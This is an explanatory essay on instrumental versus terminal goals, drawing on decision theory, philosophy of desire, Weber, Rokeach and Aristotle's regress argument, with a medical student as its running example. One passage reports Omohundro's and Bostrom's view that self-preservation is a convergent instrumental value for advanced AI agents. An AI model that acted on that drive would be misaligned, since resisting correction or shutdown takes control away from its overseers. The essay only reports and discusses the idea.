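# Instrumental and terminal goals, and how agents take on goals from other people's expectations

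## What is the difference between an instrumental and a terminal goal?

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it expects that goal to help bring about something else it wants. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent here is anything that acts on goals, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Someone who walks to the pharmacy for cough syrup has the instrumental goal of reaching the pharmacy, and drops that goal if they learn the pharmacy has closed. Relief from the cough is a better candidate for a terminal goal, since most people would want it even if it led to nothing else. Philosophers have drawn this distinction since antiquity, and they often call a terminal goal a final end, an ultimate desire or an intrinsic desire.

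A person can give up an instrumental goal without regret once they find a better way to achieve the end it served. That reason doesn't apply to terminal goals, which people want for their own sake. Anyone who wants to predict, advise or help another agent therefore needs to know which of its goals are instrumental and which are terminal, but the agent may be unable to tell them.

### A medical student's reasons

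A medical student wants a high mark in her final examination. When a friend asks why, she says it will let her practise medicine. When the friend asks why she wants to practise, she says her parents always expected a doctor in the family. She suspects she has other reasons too, but cannot yet name them.

Each goal she named could be a means to something else, an end in itself, or both. Suppose a hospital promises her a post whatever her mark. If she loses all interest in the mark, she wanted it only as a means to the post. If she would still be sorry to do badly, she also wanted the mark for itself or for some other purpose, such as her classmates' good opinion. Practising medicine may be a way to please her parents, something she would choose even if they had no opinion, or both. She may want her parents' approval for itself or only to keep the peace at home.

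People often want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) counts a desire as intrinsic if a person wants the thing at least partly for its own sake. In its example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep if the child did badly, so his desire is both intrinsic and instrumental. When philosophers call a desire "instrumental" without qualification, they usually mean that the person wants the thing only as a means to something else.

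The student's word "because" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the purpose of her goal or to its origin. She may mean that she is trying to meet her parents' expectation, in which case practising medicine is her means of doing so. Or she may mean that years of their expectation made her want to be a doctor, much as growing up in a musical household makes some children want to play. In that case the expectation explains why she wants to be a doctor, but meeting it isn't her aim, and she could go on wanting to practise medicine for its own sake after her parents had changed their minds.

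A person can want one thing for the sake of another without the first being a means to the second. Suppose a drunken reveller wakes a man, who wants to keep himself from shouting. If he wants this so that nobody throws rocks at his window, his restraint is a means. If he wants it because he wants to be a civil and tolerant person, his restraint is an instance of civility rather than a cause of it later. Philosophers call the desire to keep from shouting, in this second case, a realizer desire. For a student who wants to care for the sick, sitting with a frightened patient is likewise an instance of caring for the sick.

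People can also value something as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of test results that show a patient is healthy, which are good in a derived sense although they do nothing to make the patient healthy. The student might value her mark in this way, as a sign that she will be competent. This would affect her conduct, because a mark obtained by cheating could still get her the post but would be worthless to her as evidence.

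### The formal version

In ordinary English, people use "want" for both means and ends, which blurs the distinction. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of someone who wants to save a sister's life and therefore wants to give her penicillin. If saving her would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, the sibling would withhold the penicillin. Whether her survival is desirable seems to depend on its consequences too, yet it would be odd to conclude that the sibling had only ever wanted it as a means. This makes it hard to define instrumental values as those that are desirable only on condition of their consequences, and terminal values as those that are desirable unconditionally.

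Yudkowsky's remedy is a small piece of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. It needs a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function U that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a set of probabilities P for each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action a is then the sum, over all outcomes o, of the probability of the outcome given the action times its utility:

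EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Let U be 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies, and suppose she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without. Giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, against 0.3 for withholding it. This also handles the black hole case without reclassifying her life as a means, because "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" is one complete outcome with a very low utility.

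Terminal goals are part of the utility function, U. Instrumental goals are not a separate component, because the agent derives them from U and its beliefs, P. If the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the sister's estimated chances of survival with and without the drug might swap. Giving it would then go from the best action to the worst, even though the sibling valued her life as much as before.

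The same arithmetic separates the student's instrumental goal from her terminal one. Let U be 1 if she enters practice and 0 if she does not. She believes that revising for a top mark gives her a 0.8 chance of a post and that aiming for a bare pass gives her 0.5. She wants the top mark only because of that 0.3 difference. Suppose the hospitals then announce that they will fill their posts by lottery among everyone who passes, so that her chance is 0.5 either way. The top mark stops being a goal of hers, although her U has not changed.

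Suppose that she also likes excelling for its own sake, so a top mark adds 0.1 to the value of any outcome. Assume for simplicity that revising guarantees the mark and coasting rules it out. Before the announcement, revising is worth 0.9 and coasting 0.5; afterwards, revising is worth 0.6 and coasting still 0.5. The change in her beliefs has removed the mark's value as a means but not its value as an end, so she still has a reason to revise, but a much weaker one. If coasting also left time for evenings out that were worth 0.2 to her, she would have chosen to revise before the announcement but would choose to coast after it.

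Distinguishing U from expected utility also helps answer an old argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother who looks after her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is well. Someone objects that mothers have died to save their sons and had no time to enjoy such a belief. The philosopher answers that such a mother must still have valued that choice above the others. Yudkowsky replies that this changes the subject. The simple agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, whichever outcomes its U favours. If the mother's U concerned only her own state of mind, she would be indifferent between a future in which her son was safe and one in which she wrongly believed he was. The reply does not prove that anybody is unselfish, but it shows that selfishness does not follow from people doing what they most prefer.

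### Mistaking a stored worth for a basic one

In this simplest model, actions lead directly to outcomes, so there are no instrumental goals. They become possible once a planner represents the steps by which one event causes another. If some state B reliably leads to C, however B comes about, then a planner who wants C only needs to find a way to B. Remembering B as worth having saves effort. Yudkowsky compares this to a cached value, a result that a program stores so it doesn't have to compute it again.

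Such a shortcut fails wherever the regularity behind it fails. A person who wants chocolate may want to drive to the supermarket, and therefore to get into the car. Ripping off the car door with a steam shovel would let them get in but defeat the purpose. People handle this well in daily life, and hardly anyone sets out for the shop after hearing that the chocolate is gone. Yudkowsky thinks they go wrong when they talk about goals in the abstract and begin to treat the stored worth of B as a basic entry in U. They may then suppose that, having once judged B good for the sake of C, they must pursue B even where it no longer leads to C. Or they may argue that a creature whose only terminal goal was to spread its genes would starve because it lacked a separate terminal goal of eating, but by that reasoning a driver would need a terminal goal of opening car doors.

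His explanation is that the human mind does not label the two kinds of value. "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" feel alike to a person who believes both. Two people who argue over gun control may both want less crime and disagree only about what a ban would do. That is a disagreement about P, yet each thinks the other has a monstrous U. Less crime is itself an instrumental goal for most people, who want it because it protects lives and happiness.

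Yudkowsky supports this with examples rather than measurements, and as a claim about how minds work it needs evidence from psychology. The logical point holds without that evidence, because being useful does not make B an end. Whether a means can still become an end through habit, pleasure or long investment is a question about people, not about the formula. The student who still feels uneasy about her mark after the lottery announcement may be feeling a stored worth that she has not yet updated, or she may be discovering the extra 0.1, and the two could feel the same to her.

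### Wanting, being good, and claiming to value

The student can want something for its own sake even if it isn't good for its own sake. Her wanting it is a fact about her psychology, but whether it is good is an ethical question. For example, people want revenge for its own sake, though it may be worth nothing. Knowledge may be worth having for its own sake even if the student wants it only to pass an examination.

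"Good" also has more than one sense. A person can agree that a villain's health is good for the villain but deny that it is good that he is healthy. Similarly, a medical career might be good for the student, good from a moral point of view, or both.

The word "intrinsic" is also misleading here, because it suggests that a thing's value must lie inside the thing. In 1983 the philosopher Christine Korsgaard separated the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between value that comes from a thing's internal properties and value that comes from its relations with other things. Shelly Kagan has suggested that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable for its own sake, although its history is what sets it apart from other pens. Korsgaard's own example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people value for its own sake but only on condition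 that it is useful. If she is right, being a means can be part of what makes something an end. Some philosophers reply that all value of this kind rests on internal properties. The dispute matters less for a theory of goals than for ethics, since a person can want Lincoln's pen for its own sake whatever the pen is really worth.

What people say is another source of evidence about their terminal goals, but even a sincere statement is weaker evidence than it seems. At her admission interview, the student said that she wanted to help others. She may have been reciting what interviewers like to hear, or she may have been sincere but mistaken. Yudkowsky thinks people can't directly list their values and how they connect. They have to work this out by asking themselves whether they would still want one thing without another, a process he calls "cognitive archaeology" and warns is prone to error.

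### Where the vocabulary comes from

The contrast between means and ends goes back at least to Aristotle, who opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* with it and argues that chains of ends must stop somewhere. The sociologist Max Weber used a related distinction to classify action. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, a posthumous English translation, Weber (1947) calls action *zweckrational* when a person uses expectations about things and other people as conditions or means for reaching rationally chosen ends. Action is *wertrational* when it rests on a conscious belief in the absolute value of some form of behaviour, "entirely for its own sake and independently of any prospects of external success". His other two categories are action from emotion and action from long habit.

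Weber's two types of rational action correspond only loosely to instrumental and terminal goals. An editorial note to the translation places the difference in how absolutely a person holds a value. The *zweckrational* actor weighs several ends against each other and considers what pursuing them would sacrifice, while the *wertrational* actor does neither. A student who compares medicine with law by salary, length of training and her parents' likely disappointment is *zweckrational* even if she cares about each of these for its own sake. A student who regards healing as a calling, and would follow it with no prospect of success, is *wertrational*. If she applied only because her family always has, Weber would classify her action as habitual. The note adds that his usage shifts, and that *Wertrationalität* comes to cover ultimate ends in general, whether or not they are held absolutely.

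Psychologists were using the terms "terminal" and "instrumental" by the 1960s. A thesis by Hollen, drawing on work that the social psychologist Milton Rokeach published in 1966, defines terminal values as end states worth attaining and instrumental values as beliefs about how one ought to behave. Rokeach built a survey on this division. According to *Values Theory and Research*, respondents rank eighteen values of each kind by their importance as guiding principles. The terminal values include freedom, equality, peace and salvation, and the instrumental ones include politeness, honesty and obedience. These definitions differ slightly from those at the start of this section because they sort values by whether they concern conduct or conditions of life. Many people care about honesty for its own sake, though the survey lists it as instrumental, and some want freedom, a terminal value in the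 survey, chiefly for what they can do with it. The survey also relies on what people say about their own values.

Writers on AI use the terms in the older sense of means and ends. Their discussions commonly go back to work by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, as *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) does. Omohundro described self-protection as a "drive" in goal-directed systems, and Bostrom called self-preservation a convergent instrumental value, meaning one that would serve almost any terminal goal an advanced agent might have. People in this field often think of goals as utility functions that an agent optimises, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function, and so objects to the picture of an intelligent agent with one overriding goal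 that fixes all its instrumental goals. This objection also applies to the student, whose U, with its 1 and 0.1, is an idealisation that makes the distinction clear. Her actual goals may not be so orderly.

The difference matters in practice when helping someone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

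## How does wanting an end lead to wanting the means?

In Yudkowsky's model, the agent recomputes its instrumental goals from its utilities and beliefs instead of storing them separately. A person who wants tea, and therefore wants to find the kettle, may work the same way, or may form a second desire, for the kettle, that can outlast the reasons for it. Philosophers disagree about which happens, partly because they disagree about what a desire is.

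### Four theories of desire

The most widely held theory ties desire to action. In its crudest version, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about, which implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. The usual refinement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, adds belief, so that wanting a mango means being disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to get you one. Janet may want a mango even though she is unwilling to go shopping, because she would get one if it were less trouble. On this theory, wanting a mango already disposes Janet to go to the shop once she believes it has mangoes, so a separate desire to go there seems unnecessary.

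Other philosophers tie desire to pleasure. They hold that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be the case and displeased when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson defends such a theory partly because he can conceive of creatures that feel but have no disposition to act, and he thinks they could still have desires. Instrumental desires fit the theory less well. A patient who wants a healthy tooth may want the dentist to drill, yet feel no pleasure when the drilling starts. A pleasure theorist could answer that the patient is pleased by the prospect of a healthy tooth, or that wanting the drilling is not strictly a desire.

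On good-based theories, to want something is to believe that it is good, or for it to appear good. In *Desire as Belief* (2021), Alex Gregory defends the similar theory that wanting something amounts to believing one has a reason to bring it about. The step from end to means then looks like an ordinary inference. Someone who believes that a tooth is worth saving and that drilling will save it can infer that there is some reason to drill. An instrumental desire would be as real as any other inferred belief. Animals are a difficulty for these theories, since rats seem to want to get away from cats but don't seem to think of anything as good.

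Timothy Schroeder instead bases his theory of desire on neuroscience. He argues that to want something is to use a representation of it to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that he locates in the brain's dopamine system. On this theory, desires usually cause actions and feelings but are distinct from them, so a creature that could neither move nor feel might still want sunny days. Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, accordingly treat intrinsic desires as a natural kind, a type of brain state with a characteristic set of effects. Wanting the dentist to drill need not be a state of that type. It could be what happens when someone wants a healthy tooth and knows that drilling will help.

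### From thirst to the coin slot

Thomas Nagel thought that the step from end to means needed an explanation. It is easy to see how thirst could move someone to drink, but harder to see how it could move them to put a coin in a vending machine. They must also understand money and vending machines, but listing the thirst and the knowledge doesn't explain how the two combine to produce the action. Nagel and Christine Korsgaard concluded that desire alone can't move someone from end to means. On their view, people have a faculty of practical reason, through which they recognise that they ought to take the means to their ends and are moved to do so.

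In *Motivation to the Means*, Finlay defends the rival position, which philosophers associate with David Hume, that all motivation to act comes from desire. He first sets out three simple answers to Nagel. Thirst and a belief about the machine may together move people to feed it because human beings are built that way. The two may instead produce a new desire to feed the machine, which then moves them. Or everyone may have a standing desire to take the means to whatever they want, a desire natural selection would have favoured.

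Korsgaard's objection applies to all three answers, because each only describes how human minds happen to work. She can imagine a being that reasons well about causes, sees what would get it a drink, and feels no pull towards doing it. One could also imagine a being drawn to whatever would defeat its own ends. On these accounts, human beings differ from such creatures only by a lucky accident of psychology. This leaves out the fact that it makes sense to want the means, and that people can be moved by seeing this.

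Finlay replies that a being with no pull towards the means would not want the drink. He assumes, as he says Nagel and Korsgaard do, that wanting an end is at least partly having some motivation towards it. He argues that this must be motivation towards making the end so, not just towards performing it, as one performs the act of drinking. A parent who wants her children to be happy can't perform their happiness, and she would be just as satisfied if they made themselves happy. To believe that something is a means is to believe that it is a way of making the end so, or part of one. Wanting the end therefore already includes motivation towards whatever one takes the means to be.

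On this account, the motivation to put a coin in the slot seems mysterious only because of how Nagel describes the action. If you ask someone at a vending machine what she is doing, she will probably say "getting a drink". She is also pushing metal discs through a plastic slot, but she isn't motivated to do it under that description.

Many desires never lead to visible action, and Finlay has to explain what motivation amounts to in those cases. His example is Jason, who is in love with his brother's wife but hides it all his life, never flirting with her or trying to damage the marriage. But when he considers a job abroad, he may briefly count the separation from her as a reason against it before he recoils from the thought. Finlay thinks wanting consists in small mental steps like this, including a fleeting search for some way to get what one wants.

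The argument works only against people who accept that wanting involves motivation. A philosopher who ties desire to pleasure could reject its first step. The argument also makes some ordinary failures awkward to describe, since a tired person may want an end, know the means and feel no inclination to take it. Finlay can say that such a person has the desire only as a disposition and isn't actively wanting the end at that moment. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, thinks that no account limited to beliefs and desires will be adequate, and adds a capacity for active self-determination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) mentions a more modest idea, that some tendency to take suitable means is part of having a desire. Since a tendency can lapse, this would rule out Korsgaard's imaginary being but not tired people.

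### Is the desire for the means a separate state?

Finlay explains why thirst moves people towards the machine, but not whether they also acquire a separate desire to go to it. According to the reductive view, they do not, because an instrumental desire is nothing more than the desire for an end combined with the belief that the means would help achieve it. Michael Smith argues for this view in his part of Smith and Harcourt's *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (2004). Arpaly and Schroeder agree, and call instrumental desires "mere manifestations" of a person's intrinsic desires and beliefs. Neil Sinhababu thinks that these combinations of desire and belief should not count as desires at all.

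Smith adds that the desire and the belief must be suitably related, because a person can have both without connecting them. A shopkeeper who wants to sell more widgets may read something that implies a new website layout would increase sales. If the inference is long, or she is tired, she may not come to want the new layout.

In *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, Cox (2020) examines two arguments for the reductive view and rejects the more popular one. The rejected argument concerns Jane, who wants to stay healthy and believes that exercise will keep her healthy. If Jane is fully rational, she must want to exercise. The best explanation is supposedly that her desire to exercise just consists of her desire for health, her belief about exercise and her rationality.

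Cox answers that "fully rational" is ambiguous. It may mean that Jane conforms to every principle of rationality. One of those principles requires her to want the means to her ends, so wanting to exercise is part of what makes her fully rational. Her full rationality therefore can't be part of what makes up that desire. Similarly, paying taxes is part of complying fully with the law, but it does not consist in full compliance. "Fully rational" may instead mean only that Jane is disposed to conform. If so, there is no strict "must" to explain, because even an unobstructed disposition guarantees its result only as a matter of natural law.

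The argument that Cox accepts starts from the "striking fact," as Smith calls it, that instrumental desires vanish as soon as a person loses the desire or the belief behind them. If an instrumental desire were a separate state that this desire and belief had caused some time ago, it's unclear why losing either one would make it disappear. Cox points out that it could be a separate state and still depend on them continuously, as a lamp depends on its switch. But this explanation requires the extra assumption that the connection holds, and one would expect it to break sometimes and leave "stray" desires behind, which Cox says nobody has observed. The reductive view doesn't need that assumption, because a combination of two states can't survive the loss of either.

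Cox gives less weight to two further considerations against separate instrumental desires. A mind without them needs fewer states and fewer links between states. Such a desire would also be redundant as a motive, because a rational person who wants health and believes exercise promotes it will tend to exercise anyway. Cox regards the question as empirical and thinks cognitive science might settle it in principle, though the evidence so far is indirect.

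In *Structural Rationality in Desire*, which the philosophy directory PhilPeople lists as a 2025 article in *Utilitas*, Gregory argues that stray desires are common. His first example is a shopping list. Someone who has memorised that they want eggs, milk and honey can remember the milk without remembering what it was for. The list would be much less useful if they had to recall the recipe to recall each item. People seem to do the same with beliefs, since they work out a conclusion once and later remember it without the premises. Yudkowsky's comparison with a cached value describes the same saving of effort.

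A reductionist can reply that the shopper's underlying desire and belief include a disposition to think of milk in the dairy aisle, so no further state is needed. Gregory concedes that this is possible but finds it ad hoc. One could equally insist that people never believe the conclusions they draw and only have dispositions that arise from the premises, but hardly anyone would say that.

His second example is meant to be more decisive. A man wants pleasure, believes that a café called CoffeeWorld sells pleasant coffee, and so comes to want to go there next week. Then a friend tells him that the coffee is awful. He believes the friend but doesn't connect the remark with his plans. If someone asks him whether CoffeeWorld sells pleasant coffee, he says no, but if someone asks on another occasion whether he wants to go there next week, he says yes. He still has the desire after losing the belief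 it was based on. He is being irrational, but in a familiar way, because updating desires takes mental work.

One reductionist answer is that the desire to visit CoffeeWorld has become terminal. Some desires do change in this way, as when someone who took up ballet to impress another person comes to love it for itself. But the man will probably drop his plan as soon as anyone reminds him that he only wanted to go for the coffee. Gregory argues that a terminal desire would persist after such a reminder.

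Another answer is that the man keeps an intention rather than a desire, since people often stick to their intentions without reconsidering them. Gregory doubts that anyone can intend to do something without any desire to do it. He also changes the example so that CoffeeWorld is in a distant country and the man only daydreams about it. The man has never intended to go, so no intention can have survived. Yet he may still wish he could visit after learning that the café's reputation was a marketing ploy by the tourist board.

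The café example is a stronger objection to the reductive view than to Cox's observation about how desires come and go, because that observation concerns rational people and the man in the example isn't being rational. If an instrumental desire is just a desire together with a belief, nobody can keep it after losing the belief, however confused they are, so a single genuine case would refute the reductive view. A reductionist might reply that the man hasn't entirely lost the old belief, and that it still guides his plans although his friend's remark guides his answers about coffee. But then he must both believe and disbelieve that the coffee is good. Gregory's description is simpler and fits most people's experience of errands they no longer have a reason to run, but it is based on imagined cases rather than measurements.

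### What rationality requires

If people can fail to update their desires, there should be some standard that they fail to meet. Gregory distinguishes two kinds of irrationality. A person is substantively irrational if they want something that isn't worth wanting, or believe something against the evidence. They are structurally irrational if their attitudes don't fit together, whatever those attitudes are about. Wanting to go to the dentist and also wanting not to go is not a structural fault, since the visit has a good and a bad side. Failing to want the means to one's end is a fault of this kind, in Gregory's view, and he begins with this requirement:

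Rationality requires that, if you desire E and believe that M is a means to E, then you desire M.

This principle implies that someone who wants a beer and believes the pub has some should want to go to the pub. But this simple version has consequences that are hard to accept, so Gregory revises it.

The first difficulty is that some ends are bad. A man who wants to harm his wife does not seem to be under any rational pressure to want an effective way of doing it. Gregory's answer is that the requirement has wide scope, which means that it applies to the combination of attitudes and not to the desire for the means alone. It forbids a person to have the desire for E and the belief about M while lacking the desire for M:

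Required: not [desire E, and believe M is a means to E, and not desire M]

The husband can comply by giving up his wish to harm her, which is also what he ought to do on other grounds.

The requirement also seems to demand too many desires. Someone with slightly long fingernails knows that a chainsaw would shorten them, but it would be strange to call them irrational for not wanting to use one. Gregory rejects the reply that desires matter only when they could affect what a person intends to do. In Gregory's example, Sarah learns that some people are about to take her by force to have a healthy tooth pulled. She can't stop them, but if she wants to avoid needless pain and has no desire at all that they leave her alone, something is wrong with her thinking.

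He proposes instead that the requirement applies only when a person attends to the fact that M is a means to something they want. Hardly anyone considers the chainsaw, so hardly anyone has to want it, and those who do consider it are under slight pressure to want it slightly. Attention has to be a condition for the requirement to apply, not another item inside the brackets. Otherwise people could comply by ignoring the means, which seems too easy.

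Gregory responds differently to cases of immoral means. If a man wants a larger house and notices that he could afford one by killing his father for the money, the principle implies that he should have some desire for his father's death. Gregory accepts this, but adds that the desire should be extraordinarily weak compared with the man's desires not to do such a thing. He thinks the claim sounds outrageous mainly because people rarely mention a reason unless they think it might matter to the decision.

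The last repair concerns means to things that are themselves only means. A person who wants happiness may come to want money because it would help, and then a lucrative career because it would bring money, even if the career would make them miserable. Each step looks sensible, but the career would prevent the happiness they wanted in the first place.

Suppose the medical student wants a happy life for its own sake, and she thinks wealth would raise her chance of one from 0.5 to 0.7. A well-paid speciality would raise her chance of wealth from 0.2 to 0.9. Through money alone, the speciality would add (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.14 to her chance of happiness. But she would hate the work, which would lower that chance by 0.3 whatever she earned. Overall, the speciality would reduce her chance of a happy life from 0.54 to 0.38. She would miss this if she reasoned only from her desire for money,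 because she would judge the speciality only by its effect on her wealth.

Gregory therefore restricts the principle to terminal desires:

Rationality requires that if you want E for its own sake and believe that M is a means to E, you also want M. This applies only while you have M's usefulness in mind.

Her desire for money no longer puts any pressure on her to want the speciality. Whether her desire for happiness does depends on what counts as a means. The speciality would add to her happiness by bringing her money, but would damage it in other ways. If a means is something that makes the end more likely on the whole, the speciality isn't a means to her happiness, and the restriction solves the problem. If any contribution counts, she should still want the speciality a little and want to avoid it much more.

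The restriction does not require people to trace every desire back to its source. Someone who wants to make lasagne tonight can sensibly work out what to buy from that desire alone, even though making lasagne is presumably a means to something else. This shortcut saves effort because people can recall an instrumental desire without recalling what it is based on. It is also how they come to pursue the means to an end after they have stopped checking that end.

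An example used by John Broome and Ralph Wedgwood tests all these repairs together. A hungry person wants to be rid of their hunger and believes that dying would achieve this, but surely rationality doesn't require them to want to die. Gregory answers that most hungry people never think about this, and that anyone who did would have far stronger desires against dying. They could also meet the requirement by giving up the wish to be rid of hunger, which is easy to confuse with the more sensible wish to be full. The wish to be rid of hunger is also probably instrumental, derived from a desire for food that death would not satisfy.

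A natural way to decide how strongly to want the means is to multiply the strength of the desire for the end by the difference the means is likely to make. By that rule, the student who valued entering practice at 1 should want her top mark with a strength of 0.3. Gregory leaves open whether the rule is right, because some theories of rational choice permit other attitudes to risk. The strengths of separate desires also don't always add up. Food that is both tasty and healthy may be better than food that is only one of these, but two flavours that a person enjoys separately may be unpleasant together.

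On the reductive view, there is no separate desire for the means, so rationality can't require a person to form one. Smith instead describes instrumental rationality as coherence between a person's non-instrumental desires and their means-end beliefs. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* notes that it is unusual to accept requirements of coherence but deny that instrumental coherence is one of them.

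### Cases that blur the line

Some means are parts of their ends rather than causes of them. Philosophers call these constitutive means. For example, a pianist who wants to play a sonata wants to play its slow movement because that is part of playing the sonata. She can't replace the movement with something more efficient, as someone might replace a bus journey with a taxi, because then she would not have played the whole sonata.

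Finlay uses this difference to criticise Donald Davidson's account of how desires explain actions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light. Flipping the switch and turning on the light are one action under two descriptions, so Davidson doesn't have to explain how motivation passes from one to the other. But Finlay points out that many people want states of affairs, such as owning a 1967 Mustang, and that buying the car causes owning it and isn't the same thing under another description. Davidson's explanation therefore works for constitutive means but not for causal ones, so Finlay needs his more general claim about making the end so.

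People want other goods both as ends and as means. In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon gives health and sight as examples. If someone still wanted such a good after it stopped bringing one of its expected benefits, an observer could easily mistake the desire for one unconnected to the person's goals.

*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1983) separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between internal and relational value. Treating them as the same contrast makes too many things count as means. Suppose a song is good only if somebody enjoys it, so that its goodness depends on something outside the song. A philosopher who thinks that anything with this kind of dependent value must be a means will conclude that people want the song only as a means to pleasure. Korsgaard points out that dependent value doesn't make something a means. The enjoyment may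 be a condition of the song's being worth hearing, while people want to hear the song itself. She finds that G. E. Moore and Kant both keep the two distinctions apart. They disagreed over whether something can be a good end because of the interest people take in it, and Korsgaard argues against Moore's position.

In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan (1998) thinks that a thing's value for its own sake may depend on its usefulness, as well as on relations like the one between the pen and Lincoln. If so, the traditional contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value is mistaken. In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also accept ends whose value is not internal, such as a dress that is valuable just because it belonged to Princess Diana.

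*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) observes that people may value a family memento because it connects them to someone they care about, and may value that connection for its own sake. It also raises the question of whether the memento itself is what ultimately matters to them or whether it contributes value to something larger. A woman who keeps her grandfather's watch might care about the watch for its own sake, or about her relationship with him, of which the watch is now a part. In the second case, the watch is closer to a constitutive means than to a separate end.

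These examples also complicate Gregory's argument about CoffeeWorld. He took the man's readiness to drop his plan as a sign that the desire was instrumental. But a collector who wants to preserve Lincoln's pen for its own sake will probably lose interest just as quickly on learning that it is a forgery. The collector loses interest after being wrong about what the pen is, and the man after being wrong about what his visit would lead to. To tell the two kinds of desire apart, we need to know which kind of belief changed, not only how quickly the desire went away.

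## Does every chain of goals end somewhere, and can the end be reasoned about?

Under Gregory's requirement, a person who wants something for its own sake should also want the means to it. The requirement doesn't settle whether everyone wants something for its own sake, or whether anyone could have reasons for doing so. The medical student wants a high mark to get a post, the post so that she can practise, and perhaps to practise for her parents' approval. If a friend keeps asking her why, her answers must stop somewhere, go on for ever, or come back to something she has already said.

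### Aristotle's regress argument

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, starts from the way crafts serve one another. People make bridles so that others can ride, and cavalrymen ride so that their general can win. The higher end matters more, because people pursue the lower one for its sake. The second chapter opens with a dense sentence about whether such a series has a top. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

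1. People choose some things for the sake of other things.
2. If they chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on to infinity.
3. Desire would then be "empty and vain".
4. Desire is not empty and vain.
5. So there is at least one thing that people do not choose for the sake of something else.

The third premise is easy to accept. If the student wanted the mark only for the post, the post only for the practice, and so on without end, nothing she obtained would be what she was after. The fourth premise, which Aristotle leaves unstated, is less secure because some people may live like that. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, reports that Michael Wedin, an earlier commentator, found it "frankly implausible" to anyone not already versed in virtue.

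The second premise is false as it stands, because a chain of goals can form a circle instead of going on forever. A man might work to earn money, spend the money on food and rest, and eat and rest so that he can work. He chooses each of these things for the sake of another, but the chain is finite. Vranas lists several distinguished commentators who seem to have overlooked this possibility.

Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe do discuss circles. They answer that the man could get everything he desires and still get nothing he really wants, since he wants none of it for its own sake. Vranas replies that the man might also want one of the things in the circle for itself. If he enjoys his work, his desires have a point, even though his work still leads to money, food and more work.

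That reply weakens Aristotle's conclusion. A terminal goal can also be a means, so the man's work is a terminal goal even though his chain never stops. An agent whose desires are not empty must still have at least one terminal goal, but the regress argument doesn't show that it must have a goal that serves nothing else.

### One end or many

Aristotle goes on to discuss a single chief good for the sake of which people want everything else. But even if every chain of goals ended, different chains could end in different places, just as everyone has a mother but not the same one. The student may revise because she wants to care for the sick, rehearse with a quartet because she loves the music, and ring home because she wants her parents to be happy.

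Logicians call this mistake an illicit quantifier shift. In Aristotle's case, it would be a step from "every action aims at some good" to "there is some one good at which every action aims". Green notes in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift* that critics disagree about where Aristotle makes it. Some locate it in the opening lines of the first chapter and others in the sentence about infinity.

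J. L. Ackrill, Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach all thought Aristotle made this mistake. His defenders, including Anthony Kenny and Richard Kraut, reply that he may only be supposing that there is a single highest end and asking what would follow. Ackrill objected that the remark about infinity would then have no purpose in the sentence.

Vranas finds a purpose for it, building on Wedin's work. He calls an end universal if people pursue every end because of it, and non-instrumental if they pursue it because of no other end. If Pxy means "people pursue x because of y", the two claims in Aristotle's sentence are:

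(A) ∃x ∀y Pyx (there is a universal end)

(B) ∃x ∀y (y ≠ x → ¬Pxy) (there is a non-instrumental end)

Neither claim implies the other. If there were two universal ends, people would pursue each because of the other, so neither would be non-instrumental. If there were two non-instrumental ends, people would pursue neither because of the other, so neither would be universal.

Together, however, the claims imply that there is exactly one universal end, and that people don't pursue it for the sake of anything else. If a is a universal end, people pursue every other end because of a, so every other end is instrumental. Since (B) says that some end is non-instrumental, that end must be a. If there were a second universal end, b, people would pursue a because of b, and a would be instrumental too, which contradicts (B). This single universal end is a good candidate for what Aristotle calls the best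 good.

With this proof, Aristotle avoids the quantifier shift, but the proof assumes (A) without supporting it. He offers some support for (A) nearby, arguing that politics is the master art because it determines which sciences a city studies and uses strategy, economics and rhetoric. If every other pursuit served politics, and politics had a single end, that end would be universal. But a city's authority over what its citizens study doesn't show that they do everything for the city's sake, and the student's Thursday rehearsals are hard to fit into the scheme.

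*The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* offers a more modest reading, in which purposive activities form branching trees, each with one highest good at the top, and there may be several trees. Aristotle allows for this in the seventh chapter, where he says that if action has more than one end, the good will consist of those ends.

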